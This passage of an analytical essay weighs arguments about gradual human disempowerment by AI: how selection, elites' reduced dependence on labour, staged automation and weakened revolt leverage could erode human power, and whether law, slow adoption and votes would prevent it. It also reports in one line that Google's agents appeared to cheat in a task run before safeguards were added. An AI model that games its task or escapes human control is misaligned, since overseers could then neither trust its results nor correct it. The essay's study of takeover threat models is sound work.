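Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, give a different explanation. They sort scenarios in which AI leads to the death of almost everyone by who intended the killing, which could be a state, another institution, an individual, the AI itself or no one. In the scenario where no one intends it, people befriend humanoid robots, and some countries grant the robots legal rights. From 2030 robots take jobs as legal persons and become the main producers and consumers, while people become a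 minority of the electorate. Solar panels then become more profitable than crops on more and more farmland, and most people starve.

In this scenario, machines have their own money and votes, so there is no need to explain why human owners would spend theirs on machines. It does require the extra assumption that societies give machines these rights. Critch and Tsimerman present the scenario as avoidable, and refusing such rights would block this route. However, a co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper expected this safeguard to fail first, in a reply to a critic below the online announcement by Kulveit and colleagues. The scenario also involves more intent than its label suggests, because machines kill the people who protest violently.

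### Why obedient AI might not be enough

Christiano and Critch both assume AI systems whose goals differ from what people intended. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence even if each AI system does what its user asks. For example, competing managers might each tell an AI to cut costs and get lower costs, but the combined result could be an economy in which people cannot earn a living, which none of the managers asked for.

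Commenting on the announcement by Kulveit and colleagues, one critic doubted that gradual disempowerment could go very far if obedient AI cost little more than other AI. Another commenter spelled out the reasoning: people do not want terrible things to happen to them, so they would ask their AI systems what was coming and what to do about it, and the answer could include new ways of cooperating. But the same commenter noted that people want conflicting things, such as a secure future and an undisturbed present. A system that obeys someone's wish not to hear bad news is still obedient, even if that person ends up miserable.

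Much also depends on whom the systems obey. Kulveit thinks it unlikely that the most capable AI will faithfully represent one private person, because powerful companies and governments will build it, and weaker AI will already have changed their incentives by then. For the same reason, he doubts that future AI will solve the problem for us. In his reply to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he described a dilemma for governments. If official AI systems serve the state as an institution, elected leaders may end up approving decisions they no longer make. If the systems serve the president personally, a republic turns into a dictatorship. The critique's author asked why leaders in the first case would not see this coming and change the systems' goals, or why systems loyal to the state would not carry out its formal duty to protect its people.

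In the same reply, Kulveit also questioned whether formal power would remain real power. British officials have collected customs in the monarch's name since about the thirteenth century. At first the king had a large say in what people paid and how to spend the money, but today he has practically none. Another participant objected that kings did not lose their power so smoothly. Parliament's side fought and beheaded Charles I, James II lost his throne, and later British kings gave way peacefully after seeing what had happened to Louis XVI in France. On that reading, the comparison suggests a violent takeover followed by surrenders, which is closer to the usual story about AI. The history supports Kulveit on the narrower point that a title and a legal claim to revenue do not guarantee control, but it gives little support to the idea that rulers lose control without noticing.

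The critique's author thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either involve AI with the wrong goals or leave a few people with nearly all the power. The author guesses that everyone being disempowered after the technical problem is solved is about ten times less likely than either of those outcomes, but also tried to make the best case for it and found that case more convincing than expected. In that version, companies could build truthful AI but do not, because customers prefer to be flattered and warnings make the companies look bad, so eventually even the people in charge have no honest adviser.

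Part of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit counts an AI system as aligned if it does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregious. If "aligned" meant serving the considered wishes of all humanity, he agrees that the convincing versions of the scenario would require misalignment. A co-author argued instead that safe AI will probably perform much worse than unsafe AI, so competitors will not use it even if they know how to build it. This partly concedes the critics' point, because the danger then depends on safety greatly reducing performance. The co-author also thought that some leaders might knowingly let their AI take over in exchange for a hundred years of wealth and power first, which would put pressure on others to match them.

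Matthew Barnett, replying to Kulveit and colleagues, asked whether a gradual and peaceful loss of power would be bad. Aristocrats lost influence during the industrial revolution, and hardly anyone regrets it. This is a fair challenge to anyone who considers relative disempowerment a catastrophe in itself, but it has less force against worries about absolute disempowerment. An aristocrat whose rents fell could still take a job or marry into a factory owner's family, because the new economy depended on people.

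### Does dependence cause good treatment?

Kulveit and colleagues say that implicit alignment is easy to overlook because we have never seen its absence. This is also a problem for their own case, because if every society on record has needed its people, we cannot learn directly from the record how a society that did not need them would behave. Moral conviction, law and habit have also been present all along, and any of them might be part of the reason institutions have served people.

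Being needed does not guarantee good treatment. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved people for their income and used violence to make them work. The Khmer Rouge needed Cambodia's population to grow rice, yet its rule killed around a fifth of them or more between 1975 and 1979. In the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one defender of the argument said that even terrible governments have mostly not killed or starved a large fraction of their citizens, and credited this to people's economic usefulness. The generalisation about governments is accurate, but the exceptions suggest that usefulness protects people chiefly when they can withhold their work or their obedience. The argument is therefore better stated in terms of leverage, which explains why free workers do better than slaves. This also makes the argument less sweeping, since people can lose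 leverage while they still have jobs, and might keep some without jobs if they have votes that count or property that others need.

Good treatment does not always require leverage. Many countries forbid cruelty to animals, which cannot strike or vote. But the same countries allow factory farming, where treating animals well would cost much more. Britain's abolition of slavery in most of its colonies in 1833 is a stronger example of acting from conscience. Parliament paid slave owners £20 million in compensation after decades of campaigning, much of it by people who stood to gain nothing. But a large revolt in Jamaica less than two years earlier had also shown how dangerous keeping slavery might be.

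The argument is supported by familiar mechanisms as well as a correlation. Governments bargain with people whose taxes they need, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire, so it is reasonable to count dependence among the causes of good treatment. Kulveit goes further and says that civilisation serves human interests mostly because humans are useful to it, but these examples cannot show how much of the effect is due to usefulness. Institutions might also outlast the need that created them, as courts and elections do when every new generation grows up expecting them. To separate these possibilities, we would need cases where governments came to need their citizens less while laws and culture stayed much the same. The closest cases are countries that discovered oil.

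## The argument from rulers' interests, and how a transition in stages could prevent revolt

A government funded by oil can pay its soldiers and officials without taxing wages, so its rulers lose little if most citizens are poor and badly schooled. In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argued that AI able to replace human labour would put rulers everywhere, and the heads of many companies, in a similar position, which they called the intelligence curse. Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that gradually stop serving people without anyone choosing this, whereas Drago and Laine describe an incentive to neglect the public, held by people in power who can work out what the public is worth to them.

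### The intelligence curse

Like Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because they need people's work and taxes, or fear their votes and revolts. A state that taxes wages gains when wages rise, so it builds schools, roads and reliable courts. A technology company short of engineers offers high salaries and even does its employees' laundry, which may stop an engineer from leaving for a competitor. Drago and Laine call this mutual need a social contract and expect it to break when one side stops needing the other.

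They base this on the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and stay poorer than countries with varied economies. Economists disagree about how general it is. Drago and Laine focus mainly on one explanation, that rulers of a rentier state invest enough to extract and export the oil but have no financial reason to build better schools, which would not increase their income. They think AI will be more like oil than like the steam engine, because it takes enormous capital, a few companies and states are likely to control it, and its owners could earn money from it without employing many people.

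A common reply is that some jobs, such as teaching, will survive because customers want a human to do them. Drago and Laine accept that parents will want human teachers but doubt that anyone would pay for them. A state that no longer taxes graduates' wages would gain nothing from funding schools, and parents without wages could not afford the fees.

They also suggest a way to tell whether the curse is taking hold. In 2022 the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, got 11.5 per cent of its revenue from taxes on companies. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75 per cent. If rich countries come to depend on AI companies as heavily as these states depend on oil, they will have the same incentives. But such dependence would show only that governments need their citizens' work less, not that citizens are worse off. Norway has some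 of the highest living standards in the world, which Drago and Laine attribute to the strong democracy it had built before it found oil.

AI could be worse than oil in two respects. Oil runs out or demand for it falls, so rulers have some reason to prepare their citizens for other work, whereas AI keeps improving. An oil state also needs people as soldiers, police officers and clerks, but AI could do those jobs too. The comparison is too pessimistic in another respect. An oilfield stays valuable while its owner does very little, but an AI company has to keep spending on new models or lose its customers to a rival. Competition may pass much of the gain on to customers as lower prices, leaving owners less rent to live on. Lower prices would help people who still had money to spend, but wouldn't restore their value as workers.

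### From the bottom of the firm upwards

Drago's *AGI and the Corporate Pyramid*, an earlier version of the argument, describes how the change might spread through a large office-based firm. Such firms recruit graduates every year, give them routine tasks and later promote some of them. Once an AI agent can do the routine tasks at half the cost or less, the firm can save money by recruiting fewer graduates, without dismissing anyone. Better agents then replace junior managers, who by that point have fewer people to manage. Firms use a recession or a bad quarter to make layoffs, and competitors copy the firms that come out ahead. In the end, a few executives direct a company in which software does the rest of the work. Drago thinks some boards might replace the executives as well, but he calls this his most speculative step and expects the law to prevent it for a long time.

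The order of the stages affects how much people resist. A hiring freeze harms people who do not work at the firm, so they cannot strike against it, and most of them will never know that they would have got the job. The employees who could strike have less reason to, because they still have their salaries.

Some evidence supports the first step. American résumé records covering 62 million workers show that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI. Early-career employment has also fallen in Denmark, but firms there that adopted AI mostly reorganised tasks instead of cutting staff, so AI may not be the main cause.

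### How much rulers have to concede

Rulers who do not need people's work may still fear revolt. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, the economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the rich in nineteenth-century Europe gave poorer men the vote because they feared revolution, even though they could expect the new voters to tax them. In their model, a rich elite holds power and a poor majority can overthrow it. Revolution destroys part of the country's wealth, so the poor will accept a good enough offer instead. The elite offers them just enough that revolt is not worthwhile.

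In a simplified version, the smallest offer that prevents a revolt is

*pV* − *c*

where *p* is the chance that the revolt succeeds, *V* is what success would be worth to the citizens and *c* is what it costs them to try. If success is worth 100, has a 30 per cent chance and costs 10, rulers must offer 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20. If automated police and armies cut the chance to 15 per cent, they need to offer only 5. Halving the chance reduces the offer by three-quarters, because trying costs as much as before. If the chance falls to 10 per cent, rulers need not offer anything. (In the original model every revolt succeeds, and what varies is how much wealth survives it.)

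Citizens also have to ask how long the offer will last. Suppose the elite can pay the poor at most *T* in any year, and pays only in years when revolt is possible. If the chance of such a year is *q* from next year on, and the poor value next year's money at β times this year's, then the most that the elite can promise is worth

*T* + *q*β*T*/(1 − β)

With β at 0.9, this comes to (1 + 9*q*)*T*. The vote would let the poor claim *T* every year, which is worth 10*T*. Suppose a revolt would gain them 5*T*. If revolt is possible in half of all years, the promised payments are worth 5.5*T*, and the poor accept them. If it is possible in only one year in ten, the payments are worth 1.9*T*, and only the vote will prevent a revolt.

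So a rare threat can force a bigger concession than a frequent one. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state before real democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote. Some rulers gave similar reasons for reform. When the British prime minister Earl Grey introduced his reform bill in 1831, he told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." The timing sometimes fits too. Revolutions in France and parts of Germany in 1848 preceded democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*.

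If automation will soon make revolt hopeless, *q* is close to zero. People who saw this coming should refuse temporary payments and demand something that rulers cannot take back. The model assumes that the vote meets this condition. Acemoglu and Robinson justify this by saying that it is hard to exclude people from politics once they have the vote and have formed parties. Part of that difficulty is surely the resistance rulers would meet, which automated police could make much easier to overcome. The vote, which averted revolt in the nineteenth century, might therefore be less secure in an automated state.

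Revolts can also fail, as in the model in Acemoglu and Robinson's *Democratization or Repression?* (1999). A tough government can crush any revolt without loss to itself, so it concedes nothing. A flexible government can also crush a revolt, but doing so would harm it more than a modest concession, so it concedes. A weak government could not defeat a revolt, so it grants full democracy. If citizens cannot tell a flexible government from a weak one, a modest concession may look like weakness and encourage the revolt it was meant to prevent. Governments may then have to choose between repression and full democracy. Automated coercion would make more governments tough. It would also remove much of the doubt about their strength, so citizens would have less chance of winning more by challenging a government that was only pretending to be strong.

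Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, pointed out that automation could also make concessions more expensive for the rich. Landowners in farming societies feared democracy because voters could divide up their estates. Industrial owners had less to fear, since a factory is hard to divide and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. They also gained from some of what voters wanted, such as schools that trained their workers. In a fully automated economy, schooling the public would bring owners no profit. A large class living on welfare payments might demand far more redistribution, and owners could no longer say they had earned their wealth by working. Rulers would then stand to lose more from democracy and could refuse it more safely. Garfinkel would bet against democracy in the long run, partly because dictatorship was the normal form of government for most of the past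 five thousand years, but he does not think anyone can predict this with confidence.

### Drift, and a shrinking population

Before he developed his theory of self-propagating systems, which concerned competition, Kaczynski wrote about rulers in *Industrial Society and Its Future*, a manifesto that newspapers printed in 1995 after he offered to stop his bombings in return. He asked what would happen if machines could do everything better than people, and considered two cases.

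In one case, the machines make their own decisions. People let machines decide more and more because the results are better, until the decisions that keep society running are too complex for people to make. This happens without anyone handing power to the machines or the machines seizing it. People could still switch the machines off, but by then doing so "would amount to suicide".

In the other case, a small elite keeps control of the large machine systems and no longer needs anyone else's work. Kaczynski thought a ruthless elite might kill everybody else. A more humane one might use propaganda, or psychological or biological methods, to lower the birth rate until the rest of humanity died out. A kind-hearted elite might feed everyone, provide hobbies and treat the dissatisfied as patients. He thought people might be happy under such an elite but no freer than domestic animals.

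Lowering the birth rate would provoke much less resistance than killing, because nobody would lose anything they already have. It would also be very slow. If women had one child each on average, each generation would be about half the size of the one before. Going from eight billion people to one million would take 13 generations, or nearly four hundred years, and people could change course at any time. Very low birth rates also occur without such a plan. South Korea's fell to about 0.7 children per woman in 2023, although its government had spent heavily to raise it.

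Kaczynski also considered what would happen if computer scientists failed to build such machines. Simpler machines would still take over the easier tasks, creating a growing surplus of workers, starting with the least skilled. Those who kept their jobs would need more training and have to be more obedient. Others might do unimportant work for one another, such as shining shoes. He meant this as an alternative to full automation, but it could equally be a stage on the way to it.

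The two main cases became widely known when Joy (2000) quoted them at length in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an article in the magazine *Wired*, but left out the part about surplus workers. Bill Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and one of the bombs had gravely injured a friend of his. He called the author's actions murderous but saw some merit in the reasoning. Another friend, the computer designer Danny Hillis, responded to Joy's worries by saying that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis was talking about people merging with robots and meant to reassure him, but people could also drift into dependence by getting used to each change.

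The manifesto lists what an elite might do without explaining why it would choose one course over another. The model of concessions partly fills this gap by showing when an elite is free to choose. Its choice would then depend on what its members want, which economic theory does little to explain.

### Three ways in which stages weaken resistance

Rulers who had to defeat the whole public at once might well fail, but there are three reasons they might never have to if the transition came in stages.

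Firms or governments could displace one group at a time. If accounting clerks lose their jobs this year and lorry drivers three years later, the drivers have little to gain from joining the clerks' protest, and they may enjoy cheaper accounting in the meantime. Genicot and Ray (2003) model part of this in *Contracts and Externalities*. They studied someone who wants many people to sign contracts, when each person's alternative to signing gets worse as fewer people remain free. The best strategy is to make good offers to several people at once, then approach the rest one after another with offers barely better than the worst alternative anyone could face. They show that the people who remain can sometimes delay, but must eventually give in. The model is about contracts in general, but workers are in a similar position if their power to strike depends on how many others still have jobs. In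 that case, the model suggests that the first groups displaced would get the best terms.

Compensation can also keep people from resisting until they have lost their leverage. Suppose a government pays every displaced worker a full salary for life. The workers have no immediate reason to resist, but once machines do all the work, the government can cut the payments without fear of a strike. Workers who foresaw this could ask for a lump sum, which is harder to withdraw, although a government can still tax or confiscate it. Even with perfect foresight, each worker may do best by accepting compensation, because one person's refusal would forfeit the money without stopping the programme.

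Automating coercion before other work, by contrast, could succeed even against a united public that sees what is coming. Once police and armies were mostly automated, the offer needed to prevent revolt in the earlier example would fall from 20 to 5, before anyone outside the security forces had lost their job. People could still strike, because an automated army cannot run hospitals or power stations, but the army could punish strikers. Drago and Laine expect surveillance and cheap drones to favour rulers in this way. They conclude that autocracies with labour-replacing AI would succumb to the intelligence curse, and that democracy is probably necessary to escape it.

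### An illustration with a hundred workers

By replacing workers in stages, the authorities can defeat a group that would win if it acted together. Suppose 100 workers keep a country running, and everything halts if 40 of them stop work. The authorities want to replace 60 and keep the other 40.

If they try to replace all 60 workers at once, the 60 can block the plan by striking. If they replace 15 at a time and only the next 15 resist, each group is too small to succeed alone. If all 60 foresee the plan, the 45 who remain after the first step can still stop it. Once the second step is complete, the remaining 30 need help from workers whose jobs are safe.

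| Workers replaced so far | Threatened workers still in their jobs | Safe workers who would have to join a strike |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 15 | 45 | 0 |
| 30 | 30 | 10 |
| 45 | 15 | 25 |
| 60 | 0 | 40 |

The outcome therefore depends on foresight and solidarity. Foresight alone is enough during the first half of the programme. After that, the threatened workers also need solidarity from people who have nothing to gain, and they need more of it at every step. Uncertainty about who will be next could help them. If none of the 100 knew whose jobs were safe, each would face a 60 per cent risk of losing their job, and all would have a reason to join.

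The example assumes that halting the country always takes 40 workers, but it might take more or fewer. Machines might cover for strikers, so a strike would need more people. Or the few remaining workers might hold the jobs everything else depends on, as air traffic controllers do, and ten of them might be enough. In that case workers would gain leverage for a while as their numbers fell, and lose it only when machines took over the last essential jobs.

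Foresight is also not much use unless people know that others share it. Acemoglu and Robinson's model leaves out this difficulty by treating the poor as a single player. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova 2026), a theory of why capitalism has survived its crises, includes it. People join a revolt only if they expect enough others to join, which usually requires an event that everyone sees and knows that everyone else has seen, such as a crowd in a city square. People with only private information hold back unless the regime is already very weak. A mass dismissal on a single day would be such a public event, but a decade of hiring freezes and small layoffs would not.

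Ova also estimates how long people stay ready to revolt after their living standards fall sharply. People compare what they have with what they are used to, and the gap closes as they adapt. The readiness lasts about

(1/γ) × ln(Δ/ε)

years, where Δ is the size of the fall, γ is the speed at which people adapt and ε is the smallest gap for which they would take the risk. In one of Ova's examples γ is 0.3 and the fall is almost five times ε, so people stay ready for a little over five years. It follows that if the same fall came evenly over about 17 years or more, the gap would never reach ε and people would never be ready at all.

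This only loosely supports the idea that stages prevent revolt, because Ova takes the speed of adaptation from research on happiness, not from the history of revolts. Replacing one group at a time also does not make the loss gradual for the people replaced. A clerk who loses a job loses the whole salary at once, so each stage would leave a small number of very angry people. The authorities would probably also have to pay them compensation to keep them quiet.

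### Stages without a planner

The transition could happen in stages without a conspiracy, because automation is uneven. Drago expects software engineers to lose their work before people who negotiate large sales, and office workers before manual workers, since robots have developed more slowly than software. Laws, unions and doubtful investors would delay the change in some industries more than in others. Groups could therefore lose their leverage one at a time even if everyone in government wanted to prevent it. Journalists would also have no secret plan to expose, so no single discovery could unite the public.

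But without a planner, nothing ensures that the steps are small or come in an order that suits rulers. The same general-purpose AI model can write code, keep accounts and answer customers, so several large occupations might lose work within a couple of years of one another. In the example, that would be like replacing 45 workers in the first step. AI could also replace office workers long before it replaces soldiers and police officers. Rulers would then face many unemployed people while still depending on human troops, many of whom would have unemployed relatives.

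### Reasons to expect resistance or restraint

Compensation may last even when rulers could safely withdraw it. If output grows tenfold while the cost of supporting the public stays the same, a programme that once took 20 per cent of output takes only 2 per cent. Even a fairly weak wish to see people live well, or to avoid disorder, might then keep the payments going. Moravec thought that support funded by his robot taxes could last "perhaps for a long while" (quoted in Joy). Earlier rulers also bound themselves to some extent. Ova calls the welfare state "a commitment technology" because concessions made in a crisis become laws and institutions that outlast it.

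Drago and Laine doubt that such arrangements are stable. They argue that a regime that has bought off its people can later return to repression, and that states which tax AI companies to support their citizens could fall behind states that do not. The handicap would be small at 2 per cent of output, so the second point matters less the richer an automated economy becomes. The first point does not depend on cost, because people without leverage would rely on every future government choosing to pay, and one bad government might end the arrangement.

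Elites also compete with one another, and a losing faction may look to the public for help. In 1867 the British Conservatives under Benjamin Disraeli gave many working men the vote after helping to defeat a more cautious Liberal bill. Some historians see this as a bid for new supporters. Acemoglu and Robinson think such competition played some part but doubt that it explains the reform. The Conservatives lost the next election, and their act increased the electorate by 145 per cent in the towns but only 45 per cent in the counties, where most of their support lay. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that both parties thought reform was inevitable because of popular pressure, and that each wanted to shape it.

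In an automated state, an ambitious faction would seek popular support only if that support helped it to win. Votes would still help as long as the loser of an election had to leave office. Crowds and strikes would help much less if control of the machines decided the winner, and a faction would then do better to court the engineers who maintain them. Competition between elites therefore protects the public most early on, before elites can settle their disputes without popular support.

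Finally, later groups can learn from earlier ones. When drivers see what happened to the clerks, they may organise sooner, ask for ownership instead of a pension, or refuse to believe their own jobs are safe. Ova accepts that people learn about a regime's strength from failed revolts, and that this can produce repeated waves of protest without any single public event to start them. In Leipzig in 1989, weekly demonstrations against the East German government grew because people at home saw how many others had turned out each week.

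How much people can learn depends on the pace. In the illustration, the 60 threatened workers have to unite before the second step is complete. If each step took ten years, they would have almost twenty years to notice the pattern, but many would retire and the rest might grow used to it. If each step took six months, they would have less than a year, but half of them would lose their jobs within that year, and the shock would be much closer to replacing all 60 at once.

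## The case that human institutions and political power would prevent it

The workers in that illustration could only strike. Real workers also have savings that courts protect, and they can vote for a government that regulates whatever threatens them. The arguments from selection, dependence and rulers' interests all rest on the assumption that these protections will weaken, which many economists, lawyers and computer scientists doubt.

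Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call one such group of views the "replacement doctrine" in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Some of its supporters expect machines to do part of people's work and others expect nearly all of it, but they agree that people will stay in the economy, if only as owners and consumers. Writers who trust institutions do so for different reasons, some of which conflict.

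### Shared law

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should worry less about machines' values than about whether machines and people live under the same law. In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson (2009) describes asking a class what sort of robots they would choose. Most students wanted robots that were weak, stupid and easily killed. Hanson compared this to choosing a country to live in. People want a country where they can trade without fear of theft or murder. Nobody looks for one whose people are sickly, and few would consult a survey of its inhabitants' values. People who retire abroad have no skills to sell, so they depend even more on the locals' respect for property. Hanson expects humanity to be in the same position once machines are vastly more capable, and concludes that "it is a good law we should most strive to create and preserve".

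Retirees are safe today partly because other people care about them. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about an economy run by computer emulations of human brains, adds that robbing retirees would threaten the legal and financial system everyone else relies on. In that economy, humans could keep substantial wealth in land, shares and patents because they originally owned everything it grew from. In *Retiring Humans*, a blog post about a talk to about 70 retired people, Hanson complained that many of them still thought only empathy stopped others from killing them and taking their property.

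The essay *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* explains how law could protect the weak without empathy. It treats law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to rob a minority must first win over most of the powerful, and must do so secretly, because the rest will punish a plot they discover. If each recruit has a 5 per cent chance of reporting the plot, a plot with 20 members stays secret about 36 per cent of the time, and one with 100 members less than 1 per cent. A successful robbery also sets a precedent, so many of the robbers would have to fear being robbed next. This protection works even if the victims have no power, but it requires many powerful agents, none of them stronger than all the others combined.

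Whether such a robbery pays depends on how much damage it does. Suppose people own a share *h* of all wealth, and that the robbery and the mistrust it causes destroy a fraction *d* of everything. The robbers' wealth goes from 1 − *h* to 1 − *d*, so they gain only if

*h* > *d*

Robbing people who own 40 per cent of all wealth is unprofitable only if it causes losses above 40 per cent, but if they own 1 per cent, losses of just over 1 per cent are enough. People could therefore become safer from robbery as their share shrinks, which fits Hanson's picture of humanity as comfortable retirees at the edge of a very rich economy.

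In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi uses the example of Alaska, which has about $1 trillion of wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could change the constitution and take it. But American households own well over $150 trillion, so a loss of confidence that cost them 1 per cent of their wealth would cancel the gain. Assadi cites Russia between 1918 and 1921 to show how large such losses can be. The Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops from peasants and ruined the economy. The First World War and a civil war also contributed to the ruin, so we cannot tell from this example how much of the damage came from the attack on property.

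Assadi would also give AI systems property of their own, so that they have something to lose. He argues in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), that this would make a violent robot revolution less likely. Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a similar proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that present law traps people and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other side does, each does best by permanently disempowering or destroying it, even though the conflict would badly harm both. If AIs could make contracts, hold property and sue, both sides could gain more from trade. Assadi objects that this assumes AIs will want to buy human labour. In his version, AIs respect people's property to keep their own safe, even when people have nothing to sell.

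A clear line between people and machines would weaken this protection. Machines would not have to plot in secret if each could guess which side the others would take, and robbing people would not suggest that any machine would be robbed next. The damage *d* could then be very small. Henry VIII, for example, seized the land of England's monasteries between 1536 and 1541 and sold much of it to landowners whose own titles remained secure. In the 1830s the United States drove the Cherokees and other nations off their land without white citizens losing faith in their own property rights. Assadi replies that this made other tribes distrust American offers and worsened a series of costly wars. These losses were real but far smaller than those of an economic collapse.

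For this reason, *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* recommends having many kinds of robots and human-robot mixtures, all under the same laws. Assadi also expects the line to blur if AI systems join the economy gradually. He accepts that the protection would fail if one AI outgrew everyone else or if AIs coordinated so well that they acted as one. In January 2026 he put the chance of runaway improvement in AI software at 5 to 10 per cent. Hanson is more confident. In Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, he sees less than a 1 per cent chance that a fast AI takeoff ends the world.

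People could also lose their property without anyone breaking the law. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to use contracts and courts, as Hanson hopes, but thinks they may also come to help make law. Lawmakers who relied on such agents might raise taxes on land until most people had to sell. Richer neighbours could also outbid people. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson accepts that this could happen with scarce goods such as sea views, but he thinks modest savings and secure property rights could keep many people's descendants alive. That depends on how much people own and how fast it grows.

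Hanson's forecast also covers only a short period. He told MIT IDE, in *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), that the change could take as little as five years once it began, so everyone should have assets or insurance beforehand. He added that the age of brain emulations might last only a year or two, and that he did not know what would follow. History offers some evidence on the underlying question of how often majorities have robbed an easily identified minority, and how much doing so then harmed the majority.

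### Slow adoption and human control

Hanson expects people to retire, whereas the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect them to stay in charge. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the economy enormously but left people in control of it. Such changes take time. Factory owners needed about forty years to get much benefit from electric power, because they first had to redesign factories built around a central steam engine.

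In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in a newsletter named after the essay that "there are many speed limits between a new AI capability and its economic impact". Someone has to turn the capability into a product, organisations have to change how they work, and everyone has to deal with regulation. Suppose a hospital needs 4 weeks of programming and 12 weeks of testing, approval and staff training to introduce a new records system. An AI that programs ten times faster would shorten the project from 16 weeks to 12.4, and instant programming would shorten it only to 12.

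Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who found the American economy in spring 2026 consistent with AI being a normal technology. Growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. These figures count against predictions of sudden mass unemployment. But losses among particular groups may not show up in national averages. For example, the number of junior workers fell at American firms that adopted generative AI.

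Slow adoption is a weak objection to *gradual* disempowerment, though it would give people more time to respond. *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones. Kalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, doubts that adoption will stay slow, because profit and the race between the United States and China give firms and governments reasons to remove the obstacles. For example, once the hospital's programming takes two days, its managers will look for ways to shorten the other 12 weeks.

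Narayanan and Kapoor's other claim, that firms have a financial reason to keep people in control, is a more direct answer. Firms whose machines cause harm face lawsuits and action by regulators, and may lose customers. Cruise, an American robotaxi company, lost its permits to run driverless cars in California in October 2023, weeks after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the next year. If such penalties are common enough, competition favours firms that keep their machines under control. People's work would then shift towards telling machines what to do and checking the results. *Here's why we need to start thinking of AI as "normal"*, a summary of the essay, describes this as a new category of human labour.

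Outsiders can easily overlook the work of supervising AI agents. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues noticed in Google's own account that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines. The agents had also appeared to cheat in an earlier run, and Google's team had added safeguards and started again. So people were still supervising the agents, but Google did not report how much work this took. If a few engineers can supervise dozens of agents, supervision will employ far fewer people than the agents replace.

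Supervisors might also have little influence. *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?* describes an interview in which Narayanan seems to imagine chief executives leaving most or all of a company's big decisions to AI. An executive who always followed the AI's advice would still be legally in charge, but would no longer decide what the company does.

Liability is also limited because it punishes firms for accidents, not for making people unnecessary. An AI system that does what a company's board wants and injures no one can replace the whole workforce without giving anyone a reason to sue. So even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that firms will keep their machines under control, the people in control may be a small number of owners and managers. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although automated armies are central to the argument that rulers could stop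 making concessions.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to respond mainly through ordinary policymaking. They oppose most "extraordinary" interventions, which tend to restrict a technology before it has done harm, burden companies for what others might do with their products, and bypass normal lawmaking. They would rather counter misuse, such as cyberattacks, by strengthening society's defences. But they admit that governments have been reluctant to invest in these defences, which they blame on "sclerosis" in the American federal government. This is a problem for the argument that the same government would correct a slow loss of human influence.

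To test the claim that keeping humans in control saves firms money, we would need to know whether human supervisors prevent errors and lawsuits that would cost more than the supervisors do. We would also need to know how often the supervisors overrule the machines.

### Votes, offices and ownership

Voters could insist on human control even where it was unprofitable. In the illustration with a hundred workers, the 60 whom the authorities replace can no longer strike by the end, but they still have 60 of the 100 votes. Any politician who wants to win has a reason to offer them policies such as a tax on the machines or a limit on their use.

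*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* applies this kind of reasoning to the claims of Kulveit and colleagues. It accepts that most citizens might lose influence but expects that "the humans with formal power over the state will keep their power". It expects owners to keep their companies too, since competition may force them to let AI run the companies without checking on it but does not force them to give the companies away. As long as AIs own nothing, all the income of an automated economy belongs to people, though perhaps to very few of them. If AIs did earn wages, governments could take more than half in tax and give it to people. Governments could also use taxes on AI to give everyone capital and require them to live on the returns, so that their income would not depend on a new political decision every year.

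*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people keep their economic position most easily if machines own nothing, whereas Assadi thinks people are safer if machines own enough to fear theft. Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, in which robots with legal rights buy up the farmland, is a reason to be wary of Assadi's proposal. But machines that own nothing would have no stake in protecting anyone else's property.

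Political leaders and company heads have the most to lose if all humans lose power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. It calls it implausible that they would compete until they had lost everything, especially if truthful AI advisers warned them. They would also face the choice between competing and cooperating repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier.

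Repetition helps because each side can punish the other later. Suppose two governments each gain 3 a year if both restrain their use of AI and 1 a year if both race. A government that races while the other holds back gains 5. Each holds back until it catches the other cheating, and then races for ever. Cheating does not pay if

δ^*k* ≥ 1/2

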